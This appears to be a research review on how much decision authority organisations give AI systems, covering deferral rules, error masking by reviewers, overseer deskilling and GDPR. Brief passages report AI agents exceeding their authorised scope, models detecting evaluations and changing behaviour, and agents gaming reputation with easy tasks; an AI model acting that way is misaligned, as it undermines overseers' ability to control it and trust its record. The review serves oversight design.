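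Umpires made fewer mistakes overall after the change. They also called more balls in, so a larger share of their mistakes were balls wrongly called in. Almog and colleagues attribute both changes to umpires' dislike of being overruled by a machine. Being corrected is probably more embarrassing after a wrong "out" call, because the call stops the rally. A comparison over time can't rule out other causes, such as changes in training.

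The result differs from Athey and colleagues' prediction because Hawk-Eye checks a call that the umpire has already made, while the AI in their model does part of the officer's work for her. Aghion and Tirole distinguish their model from models of monitoring, in which everyone knows beforehand which actions are wrong and closer checking makes people behave better. Line calls fit the monitoring models because the rules define exactly when a ball is out. Choosing among unfamiliar repair plans fits Aghion and Tirole's model better.

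The insurer can choose its system's role. If the system recommends a decision before the officer reads the file, she can save effort by following it. If it checks her decision afterwards and her manager sees the corrections, she may work harder. But like the umpires, she may then favour the mistake less likely to embarrass her. For example, if the insurer reviewed only refusals, she might start paying doubtful claims.

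### Choosing what the decision-maker sees

A system can also gain real authority by proposing the options managers consider and framing the trade-offs, even though managers still sign the decisions. Park (2026) makes this argument in *Behavioural feasible set*, using Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority.

Suppose the officer's screen offers three ways to settle a claim but omits a fourth, paying for half the floor while a plumber investigates. She can reject the system's first choice, but she will consider the fourth option only if she thinks of it herself. The system's framing can also influence her, since it could describe the same evidence as a 60% chance that the claim is invalid or as a 40% chance that a refusal would deny payment to someone who deserves it.

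The usual measures of reliance compare her decision with the recommendation, so they would not detect the omitted option. She could have a low agreement fraction and still choose from the system's list every time.

Companies that buy a commercial model don't fully control what it recommends. Park tested this with 20 business dilemmas, each with two defensible options. In one, contamination in a food factory was below the legal limit but rising, and the company could keep producing or halt production to find the source. One option in each pair matched values that AI vendors train for, such as safety or honesty. Park asked each model 50 times per dilemma without pressure, then 50 times under each of three pressures: shareholders' demands, a crisis and competition.

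Park counted how often pressure reversed a model's majority preference for the option that matched those values. Llama 3.1 8B reversed in 67% of cases before *post-training* (the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and certain values) and in 8.8% afterwards. GPT-5 mini reversed in 25% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1.7%.

Post-training also changed whose interests Llama put first. In eight other decisions, it ranked shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability. It put shareholders first in 69% of answers before post-training and 28% afterwards, while the share putting customers first rose from 8% to 42%. A company that used either version without testing it would have adopted priorities it hadn't chosen.

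Park models the limit on a system's flexibility as the greatest distance that prompts can move its answers from their starting point. The measure is *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which compares two probability distributions. If a model initially picks an option with probability p, the distance needed to bring it down to 50% is

−½ ln(4p(1 − p))

This is 0.51 for a model that starts at 90% and 1.61 for one that starts at 99%. Park can observe only whether the three pressures were enough to reverse the recommendation, not a vendor's actual limit.

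A company should sometimes want a system that refuses to change its recommendation under pressure. The pressures in the food-factory case did not make the contamination less dangerous, so a system that kept recommending a halt may have been right. Llama changed its recommendations easily before post-training partly because its initial preference was slight. Park tested only small models with short prompts, and no managers took part. The experiments therefore support the claim that post-training limits what a system will recommend, but the idea that this gives it real authority over managers still rests on theory.

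Different priorities also weaken the case for AI authority in Athey and colleagues' model. Suppose the plans the system picks are worth only 90% as much to the company as the company's own favourites. With E and α both at 0.9, the payoff under AI authority falls from 0.909 to 0.819, which is less than the 0.9 the company would get with no AI. The insurer could find out what the system leaves out by asking officers to write down their own options on a sample of claims before they see its list. Officers would need time and a reason to do this carefully, because the system's list would otherwise save them the effort.

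## How can authority be tied to measured reliability?

An organisation can tie a system's authority to its reliability by letting it decide alone only when its chance of error is low enough. The simplest rule compares that chance with the cost of asking a person. More elaborate rules also take into account where the person tends to make mistakes, or adjust the system's authority as its record changes. All of these rules require accurate figures on how well the system performs alone, which are hard to get once people are correcting its work.

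### When to send a case to a person

The standard rule comes from a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for yes/no decisions. Let *c* be the cost of referring a case, as a fraction of the cost of an error. The system should decide only if the probability that its answer is right is above 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.2, a claims system should pay when a claim is more than 80% likely to be valid, refuse when it is less than 20% likely, and refer everything in between.

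The cost of a referral includes the cost of the reviewer's mistakes. Suppose the claims officer errs on 10% of cases and a review costs 2% as much as an error. A referral then costs, on average, 10% + 2% = 12% as much as an error, so the system should decide alone when its chance of error is below 12%.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows the cost to vary from case to case. Suppose a review always costs £8. If a mistake would cost £400, the review costs 2% of that and the limit is 12%. For a £4,000 mistake the limit falls to 10.2%, and for a £100 mistake it rises to 18%. Higher stakes justify more referrals, but the limit never falls below the officer's own error rate of 10%.

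The rule fails when the system is overconfident. Suppose that, out of 1,000 claims, the system has a 5% chance of error on 600 and a 20% chance on the other 400. If it decides the 600 and refers the 400, it makes 30 mistakes and the officer makes 40. If the burden of reviewing counts as another 8 mistakes, the total is 78. If the system's stated confidence is instead at least 90% on every claim, it refers nothing and makes 110 mistakes. The total is then 41% higher, even though the system's answers are no less accurate.

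*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only for someone who knows the exact probabilities, which is impossible in practice. The 2020 paper shows that the rule only requires knowing which side of the limit a case falls on. If the insurer's limit is 80%, a claim is handled the same way whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. The insurer could audit a sample of claims to find the stated confidence above which real errors drop below 12%. This works only if the system states higher confidence on the claims it tends to get right.

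### Where the person is weak

Chow's rule, used with a single referral cost, treats the officer as equally reliable on every claim. Suppose she errs on 5% of burst pipes and 25% of thefts, and three quarters of her claims are burst pipes, so her average error rate is still 10%. If the review cost adds 2 percentage points, the limit should be 7% for burst pipes and 27% for thefts. A single limit of 12% would let the system decide a burst pipe claim on which it has a 10% chance of error, although the officer's is only 5%. It would also refer a theft claim on which the system has a 20% chance of error to the officer, who errs on 25% of them.

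Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed *learning to defer*, in which a system trained on past cases can either predict an answer or pass the case to a person. The training score counts the system's error if it predicts and the person's error if it passes, so the system learns to pass the cases where the person is predicted to do better. The three researchers also prove that this method reduces to ordinary rejection when the person's error is the same on every case.

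In one example, a system is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment. If it considered only its own uncertainty, it would pass these cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the system should make the prediction itself. Similarly, if the person is biased against a group, a less biased system should pass the person fewer of that group's cases.

Madras and colleagues tested the method with three kinds of simulated decision-maker, because records of real decisions were hard to obtain. One kind was accurate and had extra information, one was highly biased and one was inconsistent. Systems that could defer to them made the joint decisions more accurate, fairer or both.

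*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) presents a method for learning when a system should defer to an expert, using only a sample of the expert's past decisions. The method treats "defer" as one more possible answer and gives it credit when the expert was right. It minimises a smoother score than the raw count of mistakes, which is hard to minimise because it jumps whenever an answer changes. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the rule that minimises this score also minimises the mistakes that the system and expert make as a team.

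The estimate of the expert's skill can go out of date. Once the system decides most theft claims, the insurer stops learning how well the officer judges them, and she gets less practice. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) extends the approach to experts who change while the system is in use. The insurer could also send the officer a random sample of the claims the system would otherwise decide.

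### Narrowing the choice

A system can also share a decision by ruling out some of the options. *Conformal prediction* produces a list of answers, called a *prediction set*, that contains the right one in a chosen percentage of cases, such as 90%. The insurer would take past claims with known causes, note the probability the system gave to each true cause, and find the cut-off that 90% of these probabilities reach. For a new claim, it would list every cause whose probability reaches the cut-off. The list might have one cause for an easy claim and four for a hard one. The 90% is an average over all claims, so the list may contain the true cause much less often when that cause is rare. The 90% also holds only if new claims resemble the old ones.

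In *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) required experts to choose from the set so they would not have to judge when to trust the system. The size of the set affects how often experts are right. Suppose the officer identifies 70% of causes alone. If the set contains the true cause in 95% of claims, and she picks it in 85% of those, she gets 81% right. A smaller set might contain the true cause in only 80% of claims, and if she picked it in 92% of those, she would get 74% right. The researchers developed a way to search for the best setting, and in their simulations the sets could make experts more accurate.

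Trials with people support restricting their choices to the prediction set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) reports a study of 2,751 people, in which people did better when they had to choose from the set than when they could also choose answers outside it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) explains that free choice helps only if people understand when to stay within the set. The experiments on advice suggest that many people don't.

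*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports a randomised trial in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. The varying length of conformal sets may help by showing which cases are hard. But a set doesn't show whether two answers are equally likely or one is fifteen times as likely as the other. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) therefore calls the best way to use a set "underdefined".

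The strict version also takes real authority from the officer. If the list has one entry, she signs the system's decision. If the true cause is missing, she can't choose it even if she knows it. The method also suits choices among many options better than a choice between paying and refusing, where a list of both gives her no information.

### Changing authority as the record changes

Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, adjusts the system's authority at every decision. The method combines the AI's recommendation with a *reference*, which comes from a process that the organisation has validated independently:

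executed decision = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference

Here α is the AI's authority, from 0 to 1. Suppose the AI would set aside £4,000 for a repair and the insurer's standard cost table gives £2,000. If α is 0.25, the insurer sets aside £2,500, a quarter of the way from the table's figure to the AI's. This works for amounts of money but not for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to refuse a claim. For those, the insurer could let the AI decide a quarter of claims.

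The weight depends partly on the AI's validation history and partly on a risk measure called *Belief-at-Risk*:

uncertainty × (1 + recent change in beliefs) × expected harm

Uncertainty is 0 when the organisation is sure of its situation and 1 when every possibility is equally likely. Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 10% chance that a wave of fraud has begun, and sets the harm it would cause at 1. If the insurer's beliefs are stable, the measure is about 0.05. If new evidence raises that estimate to 40%, the measure rises to about 0.51, and the AI loses authority.

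The measure can fall even when the expected harm becomes much greater. If the insurer's belief in the fraud wave settles at 99%, for example, uncertainty almost disappears and the measure falls to about 0.08. Dixon's objective has a separate penalty for operational risk, and the paper allows other risk measures to replace this one.

The method does not use the AI's stated confidence to set the weight. When Dixon changed only the stated confidence, the weight stayed at 0.761. This confirms that the method works as designed, but doesn't show that ignoring confidence is wise. Confidence is useful information if it reliably separates a system's right answers from its wrong ones, and an organisation could validate whether it does.

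Dixon compared the policy with five simpler ones in simulated financial markets: a fixed weight, a threshold on stated confidence, a weight based only on past reliability, a rulebook modelled on US banking guidance, and *shrinkage*, which pulls decisions towards the reference. When the AI was persistently poor, shrinkage scored best, at −0.0016 against −0.0022 for Dixon's policy. An organisation in that position only needs to quickly stop using the AI's advice.

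Dixon's policy scored best when the AI was unstable, improving or good. The score rewarded useful advice and penalised risky delegation, which suits a policy designed to balance the two. On investment performance alone, the policy and the confidence threshold had the same average rank.

Another set of simulations shows how much this protection costs. The table gives average yearly growth over 500 runs.

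| Quality of the AI | Reference alone | AI alone | Dixon's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile, then fails | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The mixture prevents most of the damage from a failing AI, but gives up much of the benefit of a good one.

Dixon also replayed real market data with stored AI outputs, altered the outputs to make them more or less reliable, and measured the *Sharpe ratio*, which is return relative to volatility. With an unreliable AI, the mixture scored 0.99 and the AI alone 0.83. With a reliable AI, the mixture scored 0.39 and the AI alone 1.56. In another replay, the AI's weight rose from 0.26 to 0.76 as its evidence improved, but the mixture's Sharpe ratio fell from 1.54 to −0.08. The policy gave the AI more authority when its evidence was better, as intended, but this did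 not produce better returns. No organisation used the policy in these tests.

### Success before correction

A validation history can mislead if people corrected the system's work before anyone scored it. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this *masking*. If a system's uncorrected success rate is *s* and a reviewer catches a share *c* of its errors, the success rate after review is

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *c*

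An AI agent's authority to act without review should depend on its accuracy before review. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time and its reviewer catches and corrects three quarters of its errors. Together they are right 95% of the time (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.75). A manager who sees only the combined figure may conclude that the agent no longer needs a reviewer, but removing the reviewer would raise the error rate from 5% to 20%.

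Masking can also hide a decline in the agent's own performance. If the agent's success rate drops from 80% to 70%, it makes 50% more errors, but the success rate after correction falls only from 95% to 92.5%. In Azevedo's simulations, policies based on success after correction gave agents 36% too much authority.

By the same arithmetic, if the insurer's reviewer checks a random share *r* of the agent's work, the delivered rate is 0.80 + 0.15*r*. She must still check 80% of the work to deliver 92%, so the insurer could safely drop only 20% of the review.

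The formula assumes that reviewers never overturn a right answer, but in experiments they often do. If this reviewer also reversed 5% of the agent's right answers, the delivered rate would be 91%. A reviewer who reverses many right answers can push the delivered rate below the agent's own, so an insurer should measure both how many wrong answers she corrects and how many right answers she reverses.

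To measure uncorrected success, Azevedo suggests scoring a sample of outputs before review, or running the agent separately without acting on its answers. The claims system already logs its recommendations before the officer signs. But the insurer must score them against something more reliable than the officer's decisions, because otherwise a mistake made by both the system and the officer would count as a success.

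Azevedo also estimates how long an agent can work between human interventions by dividing its margin above the required quality by the rate at which its own quality falls. For example, an agent that is right 96% of the time, must stay at or above 93% and loses half a percentage point a month has about six months. In the simulations, this method overestimated the time by about 20%, so the insurer should check sooner.

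Azevedo's formula for distributing work is less convincing as a rule for authority. Before any caps, it gives the most delegated work to tasks where the agent succeeds about 75% of the time, and less than a third as much to tasks where it succeeds 99% of the time. The formula makes more sense as a plan for allocating reviewers' time. The evidence for the whole framework comes from simulations and one partly reconstructed software project, with no study of a working organisation.

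### Contracts and records for AI agents

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to finish one task, using tools such as a web browser or a payment system. A person who approves the task therefore authorises many actions she hasn't seen.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes that an organisation delegate a task only if someone can verify the result. If the result is too subjective or expensive to check, the delegator splits the task into smaller ones that it can check. The insurer might ask an agent to find the relevant clause, compare three repair quotes and draft a letter, instead of asking it to settle the whole claim. This makes errors easier to find, but the final decision can still be wrong even if every part passes its check. For example, the agent may find the right clause but miss an exception elsewhere in the policy.

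In this framework, authority also grows with an agent's track record. New agents work under spending caps and mandatory oversight, while agents with good reputations work with less supervision. Permissions for high-stakes work cover only the current task and expire when it ends. An agent that passes part of its work to another can pass on only the permissions needed for that part. If an agent's reputation drops suddenly, the organisation automatically withdraws that agent's access.

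Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could build a good reputation by accepting only easy tasks. The insurer could be similarly misled if it used an agent's record on burst-pipe claims to justify giving it authority over theft claims. The paper proposes the framework but doesn't test whether it works.

Some decisions have no clear right answer to check against. For these, *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) suggests recording the condition that would have reversed each important choice. An agent might write that it recommends refusing an insurance claim because the staining shows a slow leak, but that it would recommend paying if a plumber dated the damage to a single day.

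Someone can then test whether the record predicts what the agent does. A second reader, who sees only the record, predicts how the agent would answer if the file contained such a plumber's report. The same model then receives the original file and the altered one, without the record. If it refuses both, the stated condition may not have affected its decision. It may also have had a good reason to ignore the condition, so a failed prediction calls for an investigation. The reader should also try an irrelevant change, such as a different carpet colour, which shouldn't change the answer. A correct prediction shows only that the record describes how the agent chooses, not that the agent's premises are true.

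Lumbroso uses felony sentencing in Virginia to show why human sign-off is not enough. Judges saw a recommendation based on a risk score and could follow or ignore it without giving a reason. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that, at the same risk score, judges gave Black defendants sentences 12–24% longer than they gave white defendants. The records did not show the judges' reasons. The study doesn't establish that written reasons would have reduced the gap, and Lumbroso acknowledges that people can invent reasons to suit their audience. Lumbroso's examples of successful delegation come mostly from personal experience and have no comparison group.

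### How much autonomy users give

Users give agents more autonomy without any formal contract. In data Anthropic published in February 2026 on Claude Code, its agent for writing software, new users let the agent act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving actions in advance to watching the work and stepping in.

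This may be sensible, since a user who has seen an agent handle many similar tasks has some evidence of its reliability. But the figures don't measure whether the agent's work was right, or whether users interrupted at the right moments. People who had bad results may also have stopped using the product, which would make the remaining users look more trusting.

The reliability a task requires greatly affects how much an organisation can delegate. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it put Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, at at least 16 hours for 50% success and about 3 hours for 80% success. METR warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

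Even an 80% success rate would be too low for many jobs. METR fits a logistic curve to success rates against the logarithm of task length. A curve through 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours at 80% would give about 27 minutes at 95% and 4 minutes at 99%. These extrapolations are rough because they rest on only two figures, one of which is a lower bound. They still show why an insurer could be right to give an agent a two-day research task but not let it settle a half-hour claim alone.

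If a test can identify every failure with little effort, an agent that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, assuming each attempt has the same chance of success. If nobody can identify the failures, half of its finished work will be wrong. Tasks with good automatic tests, as in some software work, can therefore justify longer delegation than equally difficult tasks whose results people must judge.

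### Competence and staying within scope

A high success rate does not show that an agent stays within its authority, because an agent that exceeds its permissions to finish a task may still count as successful. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

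An organisation therefore needs a separate record of how often an agent oversteps. Serious breaches may be too rare to show up in ordinary tests. If an agent commits no breaches in *n* independent tests, its true breach rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). After 300 clean tests, the insurer can rule out only rates above 1%, so an agent could still commit 100 breaches in a year of 10,000 claims. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, the insurer would need about 30,000 clean tests.

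Even these figures are a reliable guide only if the agent behaves the same way in real work as in tests. Tomašev and colleagues cite research showing that advanced models can sometimes detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour. The insurer should therefore enforce the most important limits outside the agent. For example, its payment software could block every payment above £500 that lacks a human signature and log each attempt. Before raising that limit, the insurer could check how often the agent's uncorrected decisions were right and how often it tried to exceed its permissions.

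## What does long reliance do to the people who oversee?

People who rely on a good system for months get less practice at the work they have to check. An insurer that keeps a claims officer as a safeguard assumes that she will still recognise a wrongly refused claim a year from now. Some researchers have found that people perform worse unaided after working with AI, while others have found no change. When performance does fall, it is often unclear whether people have lost a skill or stopped paying attention.

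### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes how automation can weaken operators' skills in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave operators the rest, which often includes taking over when the automation fails. Experienced operators can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while novices overshoot and have to correct. This skill fades without use, so operators who have spent years watching the automation may be novices again when it fails. They also need more skill than usual then, because something has probably gone wrong with the process.

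Bainbridge cites experiments showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens. Requiring them to keep a log may not help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Monitoring also gets harder as systems become more accurate. If the claims officer reviews 200 recommendations a week, she has ten mistakes to find each week when 5% are wrong, but only one every five weeks when 0.1% are wrong.

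Companies install automation because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task, since the operator can judge only whether the computer's decisions seem acceptable. She concludes that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training. She suggests that operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator.

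Her account implies that oversight can weaken in three ways. The officer may lose a skill, or she may keep it but stop looking closely. A recruit who has always worked with the system may never acquire the skill. The remedies differ, because practice without AI may restore a lost skill but do little for an officer who has stopped looking closely.

### Lost skill

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing their skills through over-reliance on AI. Direct evidence of such skill loss is scarce, and the review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study that provided it for clinicians.

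In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined records from four Polish clinics. They measured the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The clinics had introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, which they switched on or off depending on the date.

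The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

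The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something other than AI may have caused the fall in detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have hurried, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Detection also fell most at the two clinics with the highest initial rates, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance. The researchers have since said that they designed the study to generate hypotheses.

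With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, less than they had found without it a few months earlier, although this difference could be due to chance. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, the later rates would be low both with and without AI. If the doctors had become worse at finding adenomas, AI may have made up for only part of the loss. Randomised trials would then exaggerate the benefit of AI, because they compare AI-assisted examinations with unaided ones by doctors whose skills AI may already have weakened.

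Two other studies found no decline. Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors through 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% continued to improve in examinations without AI, and the others did not change significantly. The improvement is reassuring because people selected for high scores usually score closer to the average when measured again. However, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, notes that it covered a single centre and that the research team included developers of the AI system.

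The other study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, was a Norwegian trial. Life's *A technológia árnyoldala* (2026) reports that it followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and found no significant change in their unaided performance. The trial measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, many of the additional adenomas found with AI are very small. The Norwegian doctors could therefore have become worse at finding very small adenomas without this affecting the trial's result.

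### Reduced vigilance

The Polish doctors had little opportunity to lose their skill through lack of practice. They averaged 28 years' experience and did only 18% fewer unaided examinations in the second period than in the first. If AI did cause the fall, a change in attention seems more likely. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect that doctors became less motivated and focused. They cite one experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which physicians reading mammograms performed worse when they expected AI support. Oversight can fail even if people keep their skill, as when most physicians in the heart-sound experiment missed the AI system's decline.

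The form of the advice may affect how quickly people stop checking. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research in which people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their own deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. The article gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is hard to tell how much the form matters. Spatola recommends that public agencies test whether their staff can still detect failures after using a system repeatedly.

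Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, measured the unaided judgement of 67 participants in weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items alone.

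Talking to the chatbot raised participants' accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. When they judged new items alone immediately afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all of this decline came from participants mistaking fake items for real ones. Their accuracy before using the chatbot that day was only 6.8 points lower in week 4, and this difference was not statistically significant.

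If participants had lost a skill, they should also have done clearly worse at the start of the session. Rani and colleagues suggest tiredness or a temporary habit of leaving the checking to the chatbot, and both explanations fit the results better. The researchers also could not rule out boredom with the task, because they had no group without AI. They had removed the items that the chatbot misclassified, so the experiment tested how well people judge news without AI, not whether they would catch the chatbot's mistakes.

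### Never acquiring the skill

In 1983, many supervisors of automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported concern that these plants depended on skills that later generations of operators would not have. The insurer could face the same problem if its current officers have assessed thousands of claims without the system but its recruits never will.

The evidence on the effects of long reliance is thin and mixed. Rani and colleagues' participants did not become better at judging news on their own, even though the chatbot gave them evidence and arguments in every session. About a quarter started out sceptical but came to feel that the chatbot was teaching them. But participants had discussed only eight items before the last session, which is very little training.

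The chatbot's approach may also have mattered. Participants tended to detect fakes better on their own afterwards if it had asked them guiding questions, and tended to do worse at the start of sessions if it gave away the answer immediately. The researchers examined 21 conversational strategies, so some of these correlations could be due to chance.

AI may also help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had learned colonoscopy with and without AI, and those who had trained with it performed better in their later work. A system that marks growths on the screen may teach beginners to recognise growths they would otherwise have missed. But the study covered only six doctors, so differences in ability could easily explain the result. The weaker doctors in Okumura's study did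 not improve significantly without AI, which suggests that exposure to a good system may not be enough to teach the skill.

### AI agents and their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the design of current AI agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them, or that "oversight degrades the overseer". A user wants the agent to finish a task, but she also has to approve its steps, keep track of its plan and foresee any harm. The agent works faster than she can read, and its repeated requests for permission lead to *approval fatigue*, in which she stops checking closely what she approves. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

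Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign of success when they train an agent further. If tired users approve whatever reads fluently, training will reward confident, easily skimmed summaries. Users will then scrutinise the agent's work even less, although no developer intended this.

Their remedies fall into six groups:

- *Strategic friction* makes users think before they approve something, for example by recording their own view before they see the agent's.
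- *Decision design* saves people's attention for decisions that need judgement. Software checks what it can, and the agent presents related actions together.
- *Behavioural monitoring* looks for signs of fading attention, such as shorter reviews with no change in the approval rate. Employers can also plant known errors, called *canaries*, to test whether reviewers catch them.
- *Training* includes regular work without AI.
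- *Scheduling* gives reviewers breaks, moves them between tasks and divides long tasks among several people.
- *Role design* gives the job to people who have the relevant expertise and don't benefit from approving the output. It also removes targets that reward them for working quickly.

Mitchell and colleagues report no new experiments, and much of their evidence on declining skill comes from other kinds of AI and automation. Anthropic's data on Claude Code partly conflict with their account, because experienced users interrupted the agent more often than new users did.

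The remedies also have weaknesses. Asking physicians to decide first did not improve their accuracy in the heart-sound experiment. Canaries would let the insurer check whether its officer can still catch mistakes, but Bainbridge warned that operators will not trust a system if someone artificially increases its failures. Planted errors may also make the officer more alert than usual, since adding 20 a month to the system's 10 real mistakes would triple the number she encounters. Even 20 canaries give only a rough estimate, because if she catches 15, her true detection rate could be from about 51% to 91% (at 95% confidence). Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data for other purposes.

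### When people can afford to lose a skill

Some skills become unnecessary. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening it. In Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, Robert Wachter says that many doctors today would struggle to examine a heart the way eighteenth-century doctors did, without a stethoscope, and that this does no harm.

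Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, call this *skill reallocation*. Doctors who no longer have to search every frame for polyps can focus more on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about the growths they find. Van de Sande and colleagues think this becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when AI is absent, degraded or misleading.

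Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist whom Rosenbluth also quotes, thinks AI differs from a stethoscope because it needs long-term human supervision. Developers train an algorithm on data from a particular time, and its performance can worsen as the world changes. Mitchell and colleagues respond similarly to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They say a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise.

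The insurer could safely let a skill disappear only if the system made few enough mistakes without correction, even on rare claims and after policies or types of fraud changed. It would also need a way to detect a decline in the system's decisions without using the lost skill, such as comparing them with what plumbers later find under the floors. And the insurer would need a way to cope when the system is unavailable, though most claims can wait a day. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, but points out that an aircraft in flight can't stop.

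If work can't wait, the system has to be available often enough to make up for the lost skill. Suppose AI caused the entire fall in detection at the Polish clinics, and that it raises detection by 8.1 percentage points, the average in a review of 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite. Doctors would find adenomas in 30.5% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without it. They would have to use AI in more than about 74% of examinations for overall detection to exceed the original 28.4%. Doctors at the Polish clinics used it in 53%. Detection there was only 2.9 points higher with AI than without it, so even constant use would not have restored the original rate.

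Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance separately with and without AI and schedule regular practice with the AI switched off. The insurer could limit the cost of this practice by restricting it to the skills its officers need to catch mistakes. Most officers could stop estimating repair costs by hand, while a smaller group continued to assess some claims without seeing the system's recommendation. The smaller group's decisions would also help the insurer check whether the system was getting worse.

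## What do laws require when people rely on a system to decide?

Some laws treat a decision as automated if it relies heavily on a system's output, even if a person signs it. Others put duties on the person overseeing the system, or give the system more authority when the stakes are low or its user can check its reasoning. Most assume that a competent person with enough authority will catch the system's mistakes, but few require anyone to show that this happens.

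### When reliance counts as deciding

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

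The word "solely" leaves a gap, because an insurer can say that a human decided if a claims officer signs each refusal. European data protection regulators tried to close it in guidelines they finalised in 2018, which say that human review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) considered a harder case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), where one company produced the score and another issued the decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

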